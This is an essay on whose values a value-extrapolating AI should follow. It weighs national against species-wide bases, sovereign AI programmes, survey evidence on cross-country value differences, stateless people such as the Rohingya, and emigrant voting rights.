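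Song's case against a world state therefore applies to such an AI, and in one respect is stronger. Kant expected a universal monarchy to collapse because laws lose their force "as the government increases its range", but an AI might enforce its rules as well in Lusaka as in Oslo, so a despotism that relied on it might not collapse. Song also feared that a powerful country would take over a world state. Such a country could instead claim that its AI expressed the will of humanity, and outsiders would have little means of checking whether the AI had extrapolated their values at all. The worry about cultural uniformity is weaker, since CEV would leave matters alone where people disagree.

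These are good reasons not to build a world-governing AI, but they don't justify extrapolating only the values of one state's citizens if somebody builds one anyway. An AI that extrapolated only Norwegians' values would have the same power over everyone, yet it would leave out the values of more than 99.9% of the people under it. Song's argument favours many AIs, each confined to one state and subject to its courts, with treaties between the states. This arrangement would last only until some state's AI became capable enough to ignore the treaties.

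### A people's own future

About one in 6,000 people is Estonian. Suppose an AI that extrapolated the values of all humanity had to decide whether Estonian schools should go on teaching in Estonian. Extrapolation would give a Brazilian all the relevant facts, but not necessarily an Estonian's attachment to the language. He might conclude that children everywhere would be better off learning in one world language. A nationalist would object even if the Brazilian was right about the children's welfare. Estonians would lose much of what makes them a people, and outsiders would have made the decision, as Moscow's planners once did.

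A defender of the species-wide base can answer that most people, on reflection, would probably want Estonians to settle this for themselves, and that under CEV a determined minority may be able to block the change. Both replies have some force. But the blocking minority in Yudkowsky's example was 10% of humanity, and Estonians are about a sixtieth of 1%. In either case, the Estonians would govern themselves only because others were willing to let them.

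This is a strong case for extrapolating only Estonians' values when an AI makes decisions about Estonian schools. It weakens once the AI's decisions affect other countries, because the reason Brazilians shouldn't set Estonia's future is also a reason Estonians shouldn't set Latvia's. An Estonian AI that managed fishing in the Baltic would have to negotiate with Latvia or keep to limits that both countries had agreed, as governments do now. If Estonia built an AI that could remake the world and extrapolated only Estonians' values, it would do to every other people what Moscow did to Estonia, on a much larger scale. National self-determination therefore counts against extrapolating only one nation's values in the most powerful AIs.

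Special duties to compatriots may allow Austria to spend its own money on an AI that looks after Austrians first, but not to let that AI harm Romanians.

### Who has a stake in an AI?

Under Bauböck's stakeholder principle, the base would depend on what the AI did.

| What the AI does | Who would belong to the base | Who else would need a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Plans bus routes in Linz | Everyone living in Linz | Commuters from nearby villages |
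| Runs Austria's pensions, hospitals and schools | Austrian citizens, and settled residents such as the Turkish cook | Tourists who fall ill |
| Decides whether to dam the Danube | Austrian citizens and settled residents | Farmers downstream in Hungary, Serbia and Romania |
| Shapes everyone's future | All living people | Nobody, unless animals or future people count |

The entry for an AI that shapes everyone's future requires a step that Bauböck doesn't take. He ties membership to a polity's self-government, and an AI isn't a polity. He also assumes that there are many polities and that people can leave one for another, which nobody could do under an AI that governed the whole world. Someone who accepts his theory could conclude that such an AI would create a worldwide polity that includes everyone, or that nobody should build it because it would end the conditions for self-government,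 but neither conclusion supports a national base.

Writers on AI often use the word "stakeholder" much more broadly. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use it for everyone an AI system affects, so their view is closer to the all-affected interests principle. They divide AI development into decisions in which people could have a say. The first is whether to build a system for a given purpose, and later ones cover its training data, its design and what it should optimize. Different groups might deserve more weight in different decisions, and they suggest that a deliberative council with expert advice could set the weights. This would be more flexible than a single base, but someone would still have to decide who could sit on the council.

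### What sovereign AI programmes control

Many governments now want "sovereign" AI. They may mean control of the technology or control of the values a model follows, and a country can have one without the other. Recent descriptions of Canadian and British policy concern the technology. Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that Canada's framework of November 2025 defines digital sovereignty as autonomy over "digital infrastructure, data and intellectual property". The OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) says that Britain's Sovereign AI Unit invests in computing, data and the development of advanced models.

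Jain and Thakur, in a March 2026 white paper from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, also want the country to govern AI models consistently with its "values, legal framework, and security interests". The office describes the paper as explanatory, not as formal policy. The government's IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees, 44% of it for computing, and has backed twelve projects to build models for Indian needs and languages. Among the tests Jain and Thakur list for such models, one checks for bias about 85 Indian identity groups, and another includes questions on local history, festivals and laws. A model could pass both even if no one had determined which values India's 1.4 billion people want it to follow.

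*Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, led by the country's two federal institutes of technology. The developers drafted a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, drawing on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. They asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed.

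The charter probably does capture shared Swiss values, as its developers conclude, but the survey doesn't show that those values are especially Swiss. Respondents judged a finished text, and nobody outside Switzerland took part. Brazilians would probably also support the articles on accuracy and preventing harm. Respondents ranked the article on facts and sound reasoning as the most important, while the one on collective decision-making, perhaps the most recognizably Swiss, was among the lower-ranked.

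Swiss researchers chose the charter's principles, but the developers used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score how well possible answers to controversial questions followed them, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then trained Apertus to prefer the answers that scored higher.

OpenAI, an American company, offers governments help with building data centres in their own countries and a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* explains that few countries can build the most advanced models themselves, so most need to adapt an existing one. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, also sets principles on human safety and human rights. A country could therefore own the data centre and still depend on an American company for the model and the limits on its behaviour.

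Governments that buy a model may also know little about its values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report that the European Parliament chose models from the American company Anthropic to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its method aligned the models with values. Nobody had independently evaluated the method. Most of the 94 papers on value alignment that Smart and colleagues read did not define values.

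### Should a model follow local values?

Supporters of local alignment doubt that existing models are neutral. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with Western ones. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains that language models pick up the values in their training text, which for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, came disproportionately from American sources. It concludes that an AI used worldwide cannot follow a single set of norms. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also holds that no universal framework could meet the ethical needs of every use, though it places national values under universal ones.

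This is a good objection to treating an American model as everyone's model. It counts less against a species-wide base, which would extrapolate a Zambian's values as fully as an American's if the designers did their work properly. Critics could answer that the designers won't, because most of them and most of their data will come from a few rich countries. But a national model may also contain foreign judgements, as the Swiss one probably does.

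*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) opposes local alignment because developers use nationality as a stand-in for culture and reduce culture to stereotypes, such as that Singaporeans value being on time. An AI that extrapolated the values of individual Singaporeans would avoid this, because it would also find those who don't value punctuality. *Position* raises the more serious problem that where bribery is common, a model trained on local preferences would be under pressure to help people pay bribes. Some governments also require models to endorse particular claims, and developers must then obey or leave the market. Extrapolation might solve the bribery problem, because many people who pay bribes would rather live without them. But extrapolation would not help if a government trained a model on its own doctrine and called the result the nation's values.

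*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found that national models help speakers of languages with little training data, but don't always serve their intended users as well as supporters claim. It also warns that developers who act on this untested claim may neglect safety.

### Changing the result by changing the members

Whoever sets the base can choose it for the result it will give. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, looks for such weaknesses by thinking like an attacker, as a "red team" would. Designers could count only their allies, or they could pick whichever of several defensible rules is most likely to produce what they already wanted. Baum's example from ordinary politics is statehood for Washington, D.C., on which American parties have taken the positions that suit them. Similarly,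 a government that distrusted its emigrants could use the all-subjected principle to leave them out of the base, while one that liked their politics could include them as members of the nation.

Attackers can also change the membership after the designers have fixed the rule. Baum imagines a world of two countries, one that invests in AI and one that invests in weapons. The first builds an AI that follows the values of all living humans. The second then kills everybody in the first, so the AI follows only the survivors' values. Less violent methods include raising one group's birth rate through policy and, if AI systems count as members, copying them in bulk.

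A national base is easier to manipulate than a species-wide one, though neither is safe. An attacker would have to kill on an enormous scale to shift the balance among eight billion people. A government can change a national base just by passing a law that takes away some people's citizenship or naturalizes its supporters. Designers could reduce both dangers by using the list of members as it stood before the project began and extrapolating the values of everyone on it, including those who have since died.

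Extrapolation offers some protection against propaganda, because an AI that corrected people's false beliefs would undo much of the propaganda's effect. But it doesn't protect against changes in membership, since the AI extrapolates only the values of the people on its membership list.

Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard for judging such changes, not derived from people's combined values. Women's suffrage and genocide both change who counts. If the rule counts all living adults, the victims of a genocide no longer count once they are dead, so the rule gives no reason to condemn the killing. One of his suggestions is an AI that mainly maximizes well-being and follows people's values where doing so would not significantly reduce well-being. Yudkowsky rejected built-in rules of that kind as an imposition by the programmers. But a programmer who chose a national base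 would already have imposed her own choice, and she would need a separate ethical standard to object if the government expelled its critics just before the extrapolation began.

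## Do extrapolated volitions agree more within a community?

If a government expelled its critics just before an extrapolation, the people left in the base would probably agree more. A more respectable argument for a bounded base also relies on the fact that excluding people can increase agreement. CEV acts only where people's volitions cohere, so an AI that extrapolated all of humanity might find too little agreement to do much. People in a smaller, more uniform base should agree about more things, so an AI guided by them could do more.

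The strength of this argument depends on how much people agree within their own communities. Separate bases would help a great deal if Austrians mostly agree with Austrians and Zambians with Zambians, but very little if people mostly disagree with their own neighbours.

### Two communities and three questions

Imagine two communities, A with 60 people and B with 40, and three yes-or-no questions.

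| Question | In favour in A | In favour in B | In favour overall | Share of disagreement between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a local custom | 90% | 10% | 58% | 63% |
| Ban torture | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Allow euthanasia | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0% |

In total, 58 out of 100 people favour the custom, 54 in A and 4 in B. An AI that needed strong agreement would leave the custom alone. If each community had its own base, the AI would find 90% in favour in A and 90% against in B. Separate bases would not increase agreement on torture, because the two communities already agree, or on euthanasia, because each community is as divided as the whole.

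The last column of the table comes from a standard piece of statistics. Score each person 1 if she is in favour and 0 if she is against. When a proportion *p* of a group is in favour, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the group splits evenly. The total variance always divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the communities + variance between the communities' averages

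For the custom, the total variance is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436. Within each community the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The rest is the variance between the communities' averages, 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.58)² + 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.58)² = 0.1536, or 63% of the total.

Separate bases remove the disagreement between A and B, but people within A still disagree as much as before. The between-community share is therefore the most that separate bases can reduce disagreement on average. Suppose two communities of equal size are split 50–50 overall on a proposal. If the share is 12%, one community favours the proposal by 67 to 33 and the other opposes it by the same margin. If the share is 2%, the margins are 57 to 43. In either case, an AI that needed strong agreement would have little more to act on than it would with a single base. But the communities would still have opposite majorities, which matters to anyone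 who cares about self-rule.

Since the limit is an average, a particular community may be much more united than the rest. Agreement also depends on how the groups are drawn. If the 55 supporters of euthanasia formed one base and the 45 opponents another, everyone in each base would agree about euthanasia. But then the designers would be choosing members by their opinions, as the government that expelled its critics did.

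### How much countries differ

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a list of ten basic values, including benevolence, security, tradition and power. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three sets of data on how people rank these values. The data covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values, such as obedience, looked like good candidates for values shared by the members of a culture.

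*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in this research, a person's country explains on average only 2% to 12% of the differences between individuals. If so, giving every country its own base would reduce disagreement about these values by at most about 12%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because survey answers are noisy. Someone may rate loyalty a five today and a six tomorrow, which adds to the variation within countries but mostly cancels out in national averages. If a third of the variation within countries were noise, a share of 12% would rise to about 17%.

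Another measure gives similar results. In *Beyond WEIRD Psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues applied the fixation index, which geneticists use to compare populations, to answers that 170,247 people in 85 nations gave to the World Values Survey between 2005 and 2014. The index is roughly the share of two populations' total variation that lies between them, so it corresponds to the last column of the table. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* used the index to study foreign students on an American business course, whose home countries had index values of 0.025 to 0.192 relative to the United States. Even for the most distant country, about four-fifths of the variation was within countries. Muthukrishna and colleagues also found the United States relatively homogeneous across its regions, so dividing an American base by region would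 probably gain even less.

Small differences between countries can still add up over many questions. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained models to tell which country people came from by their survey answers. If two countries split 57–43 in opposite directions on each of a hundred unrelated questions, someone who saw all of a person's answers could guess her country correctly about nine times in ten. But an AI would have no more agreement to act on, because people in each country would still split 57–43 on every question.

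The between-country share also differs from question to question and changes over time. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tracks answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved apart on 27 of the questions, although countries in the same region became more alike. The spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is important in children.

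Australians and Pakistanis disagree more than they once did about whether obedience is an important quality in a child. When the survey first asked them, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named it. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. If both countries count equally, the share of total disagreement that lies between the countries, rather than within them, rose from about 0.5% to about 11%. An AI that drew only on Australians would now find more agreement than one that pooled both countries, since 82% of Australians leave obedience out, compared with about two-thirds of the pooled group. An AI that drew only on Pakistanis would find less, because they split almost evenly. A Pakistani might still prefer that AI to one whose agreement depended on Australians.

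### From values to decisions

People can agree on a value and disagree about what it requires. Hanel and colleagues cite research showing that Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less strongly. They also asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The typical examples differed between the countries, though they also varied widely within each. In a second study, 677 people could match examples to the right values even when the examples came only from another country. A student in Cardiff could therefore recognize what a student in Dharwad meant by protecting the environment, even if she would have thought of a different example first.

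An AI has to choose actions, and surveys of abstract values may understate how much people disagree about those actions, both between communities and within them. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in Schwartz's questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered in concrete situations, such as family obligations. Participants' questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, participants put conformity above self-direction in questions of law and rights, but well below it in choices about their own lives.

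Yao and colleagues also compared people of different ages, sexes, regions and ethnic groups within each culture. On their measure of distance between answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, these groups differed by 0.306 and the four cultures by 0.354. Small groups give noisier results, but noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference between groups, because random samples from a community matched the whole community better than its demographic groups did. The comparison covers only four Asian countries, three of which share a Confucian history, so adding Sweden or Nigeria would probably widen the gap between cultures. Still, extrapolating only the values of Japanese people would keep many of the disagreements that an AI's designers might hope to exclude.

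*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) also found that people's preferences varied widely within each country it studied. The 21 language models it tested gave such similar answers that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. *PLURAL* (2026) found that training models on data from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's, so the data do contain national differences. But it used national averages as the target, and it notes that people often contest their own society's values. An average can hide that disagreement, as it would in a country where 55% favour euthanasia and 45% oppose it.

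Designers who use language models to simulate a community could easily overestimate how much its members agree. When Yao and colleagues had models play members of different cultures, the simulated people varied less than the real ones. They also resembled adults under 45 more closely than older people, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

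### What growing up together might do

Extrapolation could make the between-community share smaller or larger. Suppose most people in B oppose A's custom because they wrongly believe it spreads disease. Once they learned that it doesn't, 90% of them might support it, and separate bases would no longer help. On euthanasia, further thought might turn A strongly in favour and B strongly against, and separate bases would then help a great deal.

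Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that people would agree more after extrapolation. Some disagreements come from mistakes about facts or from poor reasoning, and others from impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. Finally, he hopes that people who "had grown up farther together" would have made one another kinder.

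But he doesn't promise that this will be enough. Humanity may not want anything coherent, and designers who forced an answer out of the AI would no longer be asking what humanity wants. He would let the AI vary how far it extrapolated and try the steps in a different order, but if neither produced agreement, he would have it stop.

With a national base, growing up together means growing up with compatriots. If an AI modeled Estonians learning from and arguing with only other Estonians, they might come to agree more with one another and less with Latvians. Something similar may have happened in the regions that Jackson and Medvedev studied, where countries within a region became more alike while countries worldwide became less so. The Estonian base would then show strong agreement partly because its members had never heard the Latvians' replies. A species-wide base would expose them to those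 replies, though hearing other people's views can also make people hold their own more firmly.

### When ideals pull people apart

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that extrapolation would make agreement harder. In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, he compares people such as a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies have little bearing on whether they are rude or compassionate in everyday life, more on how they vote and give to charity, and most on how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. On that scale, he thinks, one person's paradise would almost always be hell for the others. Extrapolation would make people more like who they wish to be, which would give these ideals more weight. "The more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes," he concludes, and he would rather find what humanity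 agrees on first and extrapolate afterwards.

One reply to Armstrong is that the AI need not extrapolate slogans. It would work out what the Christian would choose if she expected the same concrete results as the AI did, rather than model her angry reaction to being told that God doesn't exist. Armstrong also thinks people differ less in concrete, everyday matters. This helps, but another comment in the same discussion points out that social pressure makes people behave alike without giving them the same values. A libertarian and a Marxist may both queue politely because they have to live with their neighbours, but an AI that could give either of them a new world would remove that pressure.

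Another participant in the discussion expects people to compromise on shared goals instead of trying to conquer those they disagree with, and sees growing cooperation in history. But people can cooperate without coming to share values, and Jackson and Medvedev found that values had diverged between countries, most of all on tolerance.

Even if Armstrong is right, his argument gives little support to a national base. All four of his characters could live in Linz, and extrapolation would still make their values diverge. Only a community with a single ideology, such as a monastery, would clearly avoid this problem.

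A commenter suggests an archipelago, in which the AI extrapolates each community's volition separately and serves each one. The objection is that this would make the division permanent, even if people later learned something that made them horrified by it. Yudkowsky objects similarly to extrapolating each individual separately. People who are extrapolated together can decide to split up later, but those extrapolated separately have no way to rewrite the rules that divide them. This is a good reason not to start with an irreversible division, though it has less force if the communities can later agree to merge.

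### A base of Nobel laureates

A 2011 proposal would have the AI extrapolate the volitions of a fairly uniform group far smaller than a nation, such as winners of the Nobel Prizes, perhaps without the Peace Prize. Such people would have fewer conflicting goals, so the AI would be more likely to reach an answer. Scanning seven billion brains might also be impossible, and many people would refuse. The proposal's author expected laureates to be kinder on reflection than humanity as a whole, and thought that leaving everyone else out was a minor wrong compared with the happiness and suffering at stake.

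Critics answered that laureates stand out mainly for their intelligence, which extrapolation is supposed to give everyone anyway. Winning a prize for chemistry is not much evidence of good character. One critic worried about relying on people with similar backgrounds, similar ideas and unusually large egos. Another pointed out that if designers couldn't scan everyone, they could choose people by lottery.

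A small base can be as divided as a large one. If the lottery draws 1,000 people at random, their split on a yes-or-no question will usually be within about three percentage points of the whole world's, so they will be about as divided as the world. A small base agrees more only if its members are alike, and the critics distrusted that likeness.

Yudkowsky considered giving more weight to wise and kind people, but strongly disliked the idea. Someone would have to decide what counts as wisdom, and programmers who did so would be taking over the world by proxy. If even the best people are not good enough as they are, the AI has to extrapolate them further, and he asks why it should not then extrapolate everyone. Supporters of a selective base could reply that some people need less extrapolation, so the AI would have fewer chances to get them wrong. That reply is reasonable, but it would justify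 choosing people for their moral judgement, which neither a Nobel Prize nor citizenship measures.

### Too abstract to follow

Everyone may share some values, but only vague ones. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that as an AI serves more people, they soon have no specific preferences in common. Values that apply to everyone, such as justice, fairness and welfare, are too coarse to determine what an AI should do. LaCroix therefore expects alignment to become harder as systems do more kinds of things, in more places, for more varied people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it had a narrow goal and few people had a direct interest in it.

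If an AI could act only on values that everybody in its base shares, however, a national base would fail too. Suppose each person has a 99% chance of sharing a given value, independently of everyone else. The chance that all 60 people in A share it is about 55%, but for a thousand people it is less than 1 in 20,000. For Estonia, with well over a million people, the chance is practically zero, as it is for humanity.

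CEV requires strong agreement but not unanimity. In the example, 98% support a ban on torture, and the ban is specific enough to rule out particular acts. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to give civilization "emergency first aid" and leave most of the future to them. A few widely supported measures might be enough for that, though not for designing a school curriculum.

People can also agree on an action for different reasons. In Yao and colleagues' study, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accuracy, while the Chinese participant cared most about social harm and public order. An AI that looked only for shared values might miss this agreement.

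LaCroix's objection is strongest where people share a word but not a practice, as with equality in Turkey. *Culture in the Code* uses anthropologists' distinction between thin description, which records only that an eyelid closed, and thick description, which also records whether it was a wink or a twitch. An AI would need a thick description of Turkish families to apply equality to them, and Turkish people are the best source for one. But a species-wide base includes Turkish people, so the need for thick description is a reason to study each community closely, whoever else is in the base.

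### Agreement without the neighbours

The survey figures all describe what people think now. No survey has measured what someone would believe after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, and then growing up for another fifty years, as Yudkowsky imagines. The low shares found so far make it doubtful that national bases would agree much more than humanity does, but they put no upper limit on the differences that might appear after extrapolation.

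Better evidence would not settle whether a community may act on its agreement. A's custom supports separate bases if it affects only A. But suppose all 60 people in A want to empty their sewage into the river that B drinks from, and all 40 people in B object. A joint base would split 60 to 40, and B's strong opposition would probably stop an AI that needed broad agreement. With separate bases, A's AI would find unanimous support. Separate bases would remove the disagreement because it is all between the communities, but A's base would exclude everyone who drinks the water.

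## Stateless people, refugees and diasporas

If every state built an AI that followed its own members' values, as some supporters of sovereign AI want, a person's values would count only in the AIs of states that recognized her as a member. For most people, that would be exactly one AI. A dual citizen's values could count in two, and a stateless person's could count in none.

### Belonging to no state

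A stateless person is someone no country recognizes as a national. The United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR, estimates in *Figures at a glance* that there were about 4.7 million stateless people and 41.7 million refugees in mid-2026. The groups overlap, but most refugees are nationals of the state they fled. Many stateless people have never left the country where they were born.

UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) gives a figure of 4.5 million stateless people at the end of 2025, but the true number is probably much higher, because the data come from only 100 countries and some of the countries that report nothing have known stateless populations. In an older paper, UNHCR named China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria among the countries that did not report. At the time, it had counted 3.9 million stateless people but estimated the total at 10 million or more.

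Some people become stateless because nationality laws leave gaps. Suppose a couple come from a country that gives citizenship only to babies born on its soil, and they have a daughter in a country that gives it only to the children of its citizens. Neither country's law makes her a citizen. If the two countries swapped rules, she would have two citizenships. Many countries have exceptions for such children, but an exception may not help a family that cannot prove where it came from.

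New borders also leave people stateless. North Macedonia resolved its last known cases from the breakup of Yugoslavia only in 2025. French colonial rulers brought migrants to Côte d'Ivoire to work on plantations. According to the Human Rights Research Center, many who stayed after independence in 1960 could not get Ivorian nationality. UNHCR now counts 931,000 stateless people there.

### The Rohingya

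Governments can also make people stateless deliberately. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. The country's rulers have long called them "Bengali" and treated them as descendants of colonial-era immigrants, and a 1982 law excluded them from full citizenship. According to the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026), Myanmar recognizes Rohingya as citizens only if they can prove residence before 1948, the year of independence. They lost the vote in 2015, as The Jakarta Post's *Stateless Rohingya rue Myanmar's election from exile* (2025) reports, when most other people in Myanmar were gaining freedoms.

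In 2017, an army campaign in Myanmar drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. UNHCR counts 1.8 million stateless Rohingya, about 1.2 million of whom are refugees in Bangladesh. The Rohingya make up 41% of all known stateless people. *Statelessness as a Barrier to Self-Determination* (Alam 2026) calls their treatment "the deliberate engineering of legal nonpersonhood".

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. The court had never found a state guilty of genocide, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), lists discriminatory legislation among the factors relevant to inferring that Myanmar intended to destroy the group. *In Gambia v. Myanmar, the ICJ Links Statelessness to Genocide*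 (Stewart, 2026) notes that the court had never given an opinion on the rights of stateless people.

Because the Rohingya were stateless, they could not vote out the politicians who threatened them, and no other government had a duty to protect them. Statelessness did not make the killings inevitable, and most stateless people elsewhere have not suffered anything similar.

### The right to have rights

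The philosopher Hannah Arendt fled Nazi Germany in 1933, lost her German citizenship and became an American citizen in 1951. That year, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she argued that rights in practice depend on membership. Eighteenth-century declarations had promised rights to everyone simply for being human, yet when people lost their citizenship between the world wars, no authority would enforce those rights. She wrote that they lacked a "right to have rights", by which she meant a place in a community that would listen to their claims and act on them. She observed that a stateless person could sometimes improve her legal position by committing a small theft, because a court then had to treat her like any other defendant.

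Human rights law has changed a good deal since then. A stateless person in Vienna can now take Austria to the European Court of Human Rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone has a right to a nationality, but not which state must provide it. UNHCR reports that stateless people often still cannot go to school, see a doctor, work legally or get married.

The genocide case supports Arendt. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, so the Rohingya could not sue Myanmar and had to wait for the Gambia, a country on another continent, to do so. A refugee named Rahim made a similar point to The Jakarta Post: "If I were a citizen, I would negotiate for my rights."

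If states built AIs only for their own citizens, Arendt's problem would reappear. No AI would extrapolate Rahim's values, even if each AI followed the values of its state's citizens perfectly and every designer believed that all human beings matter equally.

### Should emigrants keep the vote?

Emigrants raise the opposite problem, because they may belong to more than one state. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra argued in 2005 that citizens who settle abroad permanently should lose the vote in their country of origin. Democratic theorists usually say that resident foreigners should vote because they live under the law. By the same reasoning, he argued, people who no longer live under the law should not help to make it. Otherwise an emigrant could vote to tax her former neighbours without having to pay the tax herself.

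Harry Shindler, a British war veteran, moved to Italy in 1982. He could not vote in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union because Britons at that time lost their vote after 15 years abroad, although the result put his right to live in Italy at risk. López-Guerra's supporters can say that the result affected Shindler without making him subject to British law. But Britain was about to take away his EU citizenship, which he held only because he was British. Emigrants remain subject to the laws that define their citizenship, even if they escape most of the others. That is a good reason to let them vote on questions that affect their citizenship, though not on matters such as hospital budgets.

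Bauböck would let emigrants remain members because they still have a stake in the country where they grew up, though their descendants abroad would eventually lose membership. In *Morphing the Demos into the right shape*, Bauböck (2015) adds that emigrants can belong to a state by birth and to a city by residence at the same time. The Turkish cook in Linz could remain a Turkish citizen and also be a full citizen of Linz.

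The two views would affect the cook very differently. If Turkey took away her vote under López-Guerra's rule while Austria still let only its own citizens vote in national elections, she would have no national vote anywhere. López-Guerra also wanted resident foreigners to have the vote, so his full scheme would let her vote in Austria. But no country controls what the others do, and a country that adopted only his rule for emigrants would create the same sort of gap as mismatched nationality laws.

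Blatter and Schlenker (2013), in *Between nationalism and globalism*, reject the assumption that citizenship must be all or nothing. They propose that states give migrants rights in proportion to their "biographical subjection", the share of their lives spent under the state's laws. On a simple reading, a 40-year-old who left Turkey for Austria at 24 would have 60% of a claim in Turkey and 40% in Austria. Nobody can cast 60% of a vote, but states can give emigrants a limited number of representatives, as France does by electing 11 of its 577 deputies from districts abroad.

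This fits most migrants' lives better than a cut-off after 15 years. But it measures only people's past in a country, not how much new laws will affect them. A man of 70 who left Turkey at 50 would have a much larger claim there than a Syrian of 30 who arrived two years ago and will probably stay for life. Asking, as Bauböck does, whose future depends on the country gives a more sensible answer here, though that is harder to measure.

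### Zero times, once or twice

The table shows how many times each of four people would be counted if each state built an AI for its own members and all states used the same rule.

| Person | By citizenship | By residence | By stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer in Côte d'Ivoire, descended from plantation workers, who has no nationality | **Zero times** | **Once**, in Côte d'Ivoire | **Once**, in Côte d'Ivoire |
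| A Sudanese teacher in a refugee camp in Chad | **Once**, in Sudan | **Once**, in Chad, or **zero times** if camps don't count as residence | **Once**, in Sudan, or **twice** after many years in Chad |
| A nurse in Berlin who grew up in Turkey and has both citizenships | **Twice** | **Once**, in Germany | **Twice** |
| A dentist in Buenos Aires, Argentine by birth, who has Italian citizenship through an emigrant grandfather | **Twice** | **Once**, in Argentina | **Once**, in Argentina |

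Citizenship gives the least defensible results. The dentist counts in Italy even if she has never been there, while the farmer doesn't count in the only country he has ever lived in. The rule leaves out the people with the least protection and gives extra places to people who already have two governments to turn to.

Counting a dual citizen twice can be fair. German decisions shape the nurse's working life, and Turkish ones may shape her parents' care and her own retirement. As long as the German AI deals only with Germany and the Turkish AI only with Turkey, she has one share in each, like everyone else there. It becomes unfair when the two AIs negotiate about something that affects everybody. In 2014 Giovanni di Lorenzo, a German newspaper editor who is also an Italian citizen, said on television that he had voted twice in the European Parliament election, once for each country. EU law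 forbids this because both votes help choose the same parliament. AIs that made joint decisions would need a similar rule, perhaps one that split a dual citizen's weight between her two countries.

The Sudanese teacher counts at least once under every rule, provided camps count as residence, but that may not help her much. A citizenship rule would put her in the base of the state she fled, whose officials might run the AI. A residence rule would put her in Chad's, and Chad may not have a capable AI. Low- and middle-income countries host 71% of refugees, so a residence rule would put most refugees in the bases of countries that can least afford to build an AI.

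### Four repairs

**Counting people where they live** would work well for the Ivorian farmer. For the Rohingya, it would add 1.2 million people to Bangladesh's base, where they would make up less than 1%. It would also remove them from Myanmar's base, so Myanmar would have changed its base by driving people out. This is a milder version of the attack Baum imagines, in which one country kills another's population. The International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to let the Rohingya return safely, but if Myanmar refuses, the court can only report it to the Security Council.

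Designers could use the place where people lived before they fled, but they would then have to decide how far back to go. The United Nations has registered about six million Palestinian refugees, most of whom were born after their families left. Residence also depends on whom officials register. In 2025, UNHCR added 136,500 Rohingya to its figures after Bangladesh decided to let them stay in the camps and receive aid. A base drawn from the previous year's register would have missed them, including some who had arrived in earlier years.

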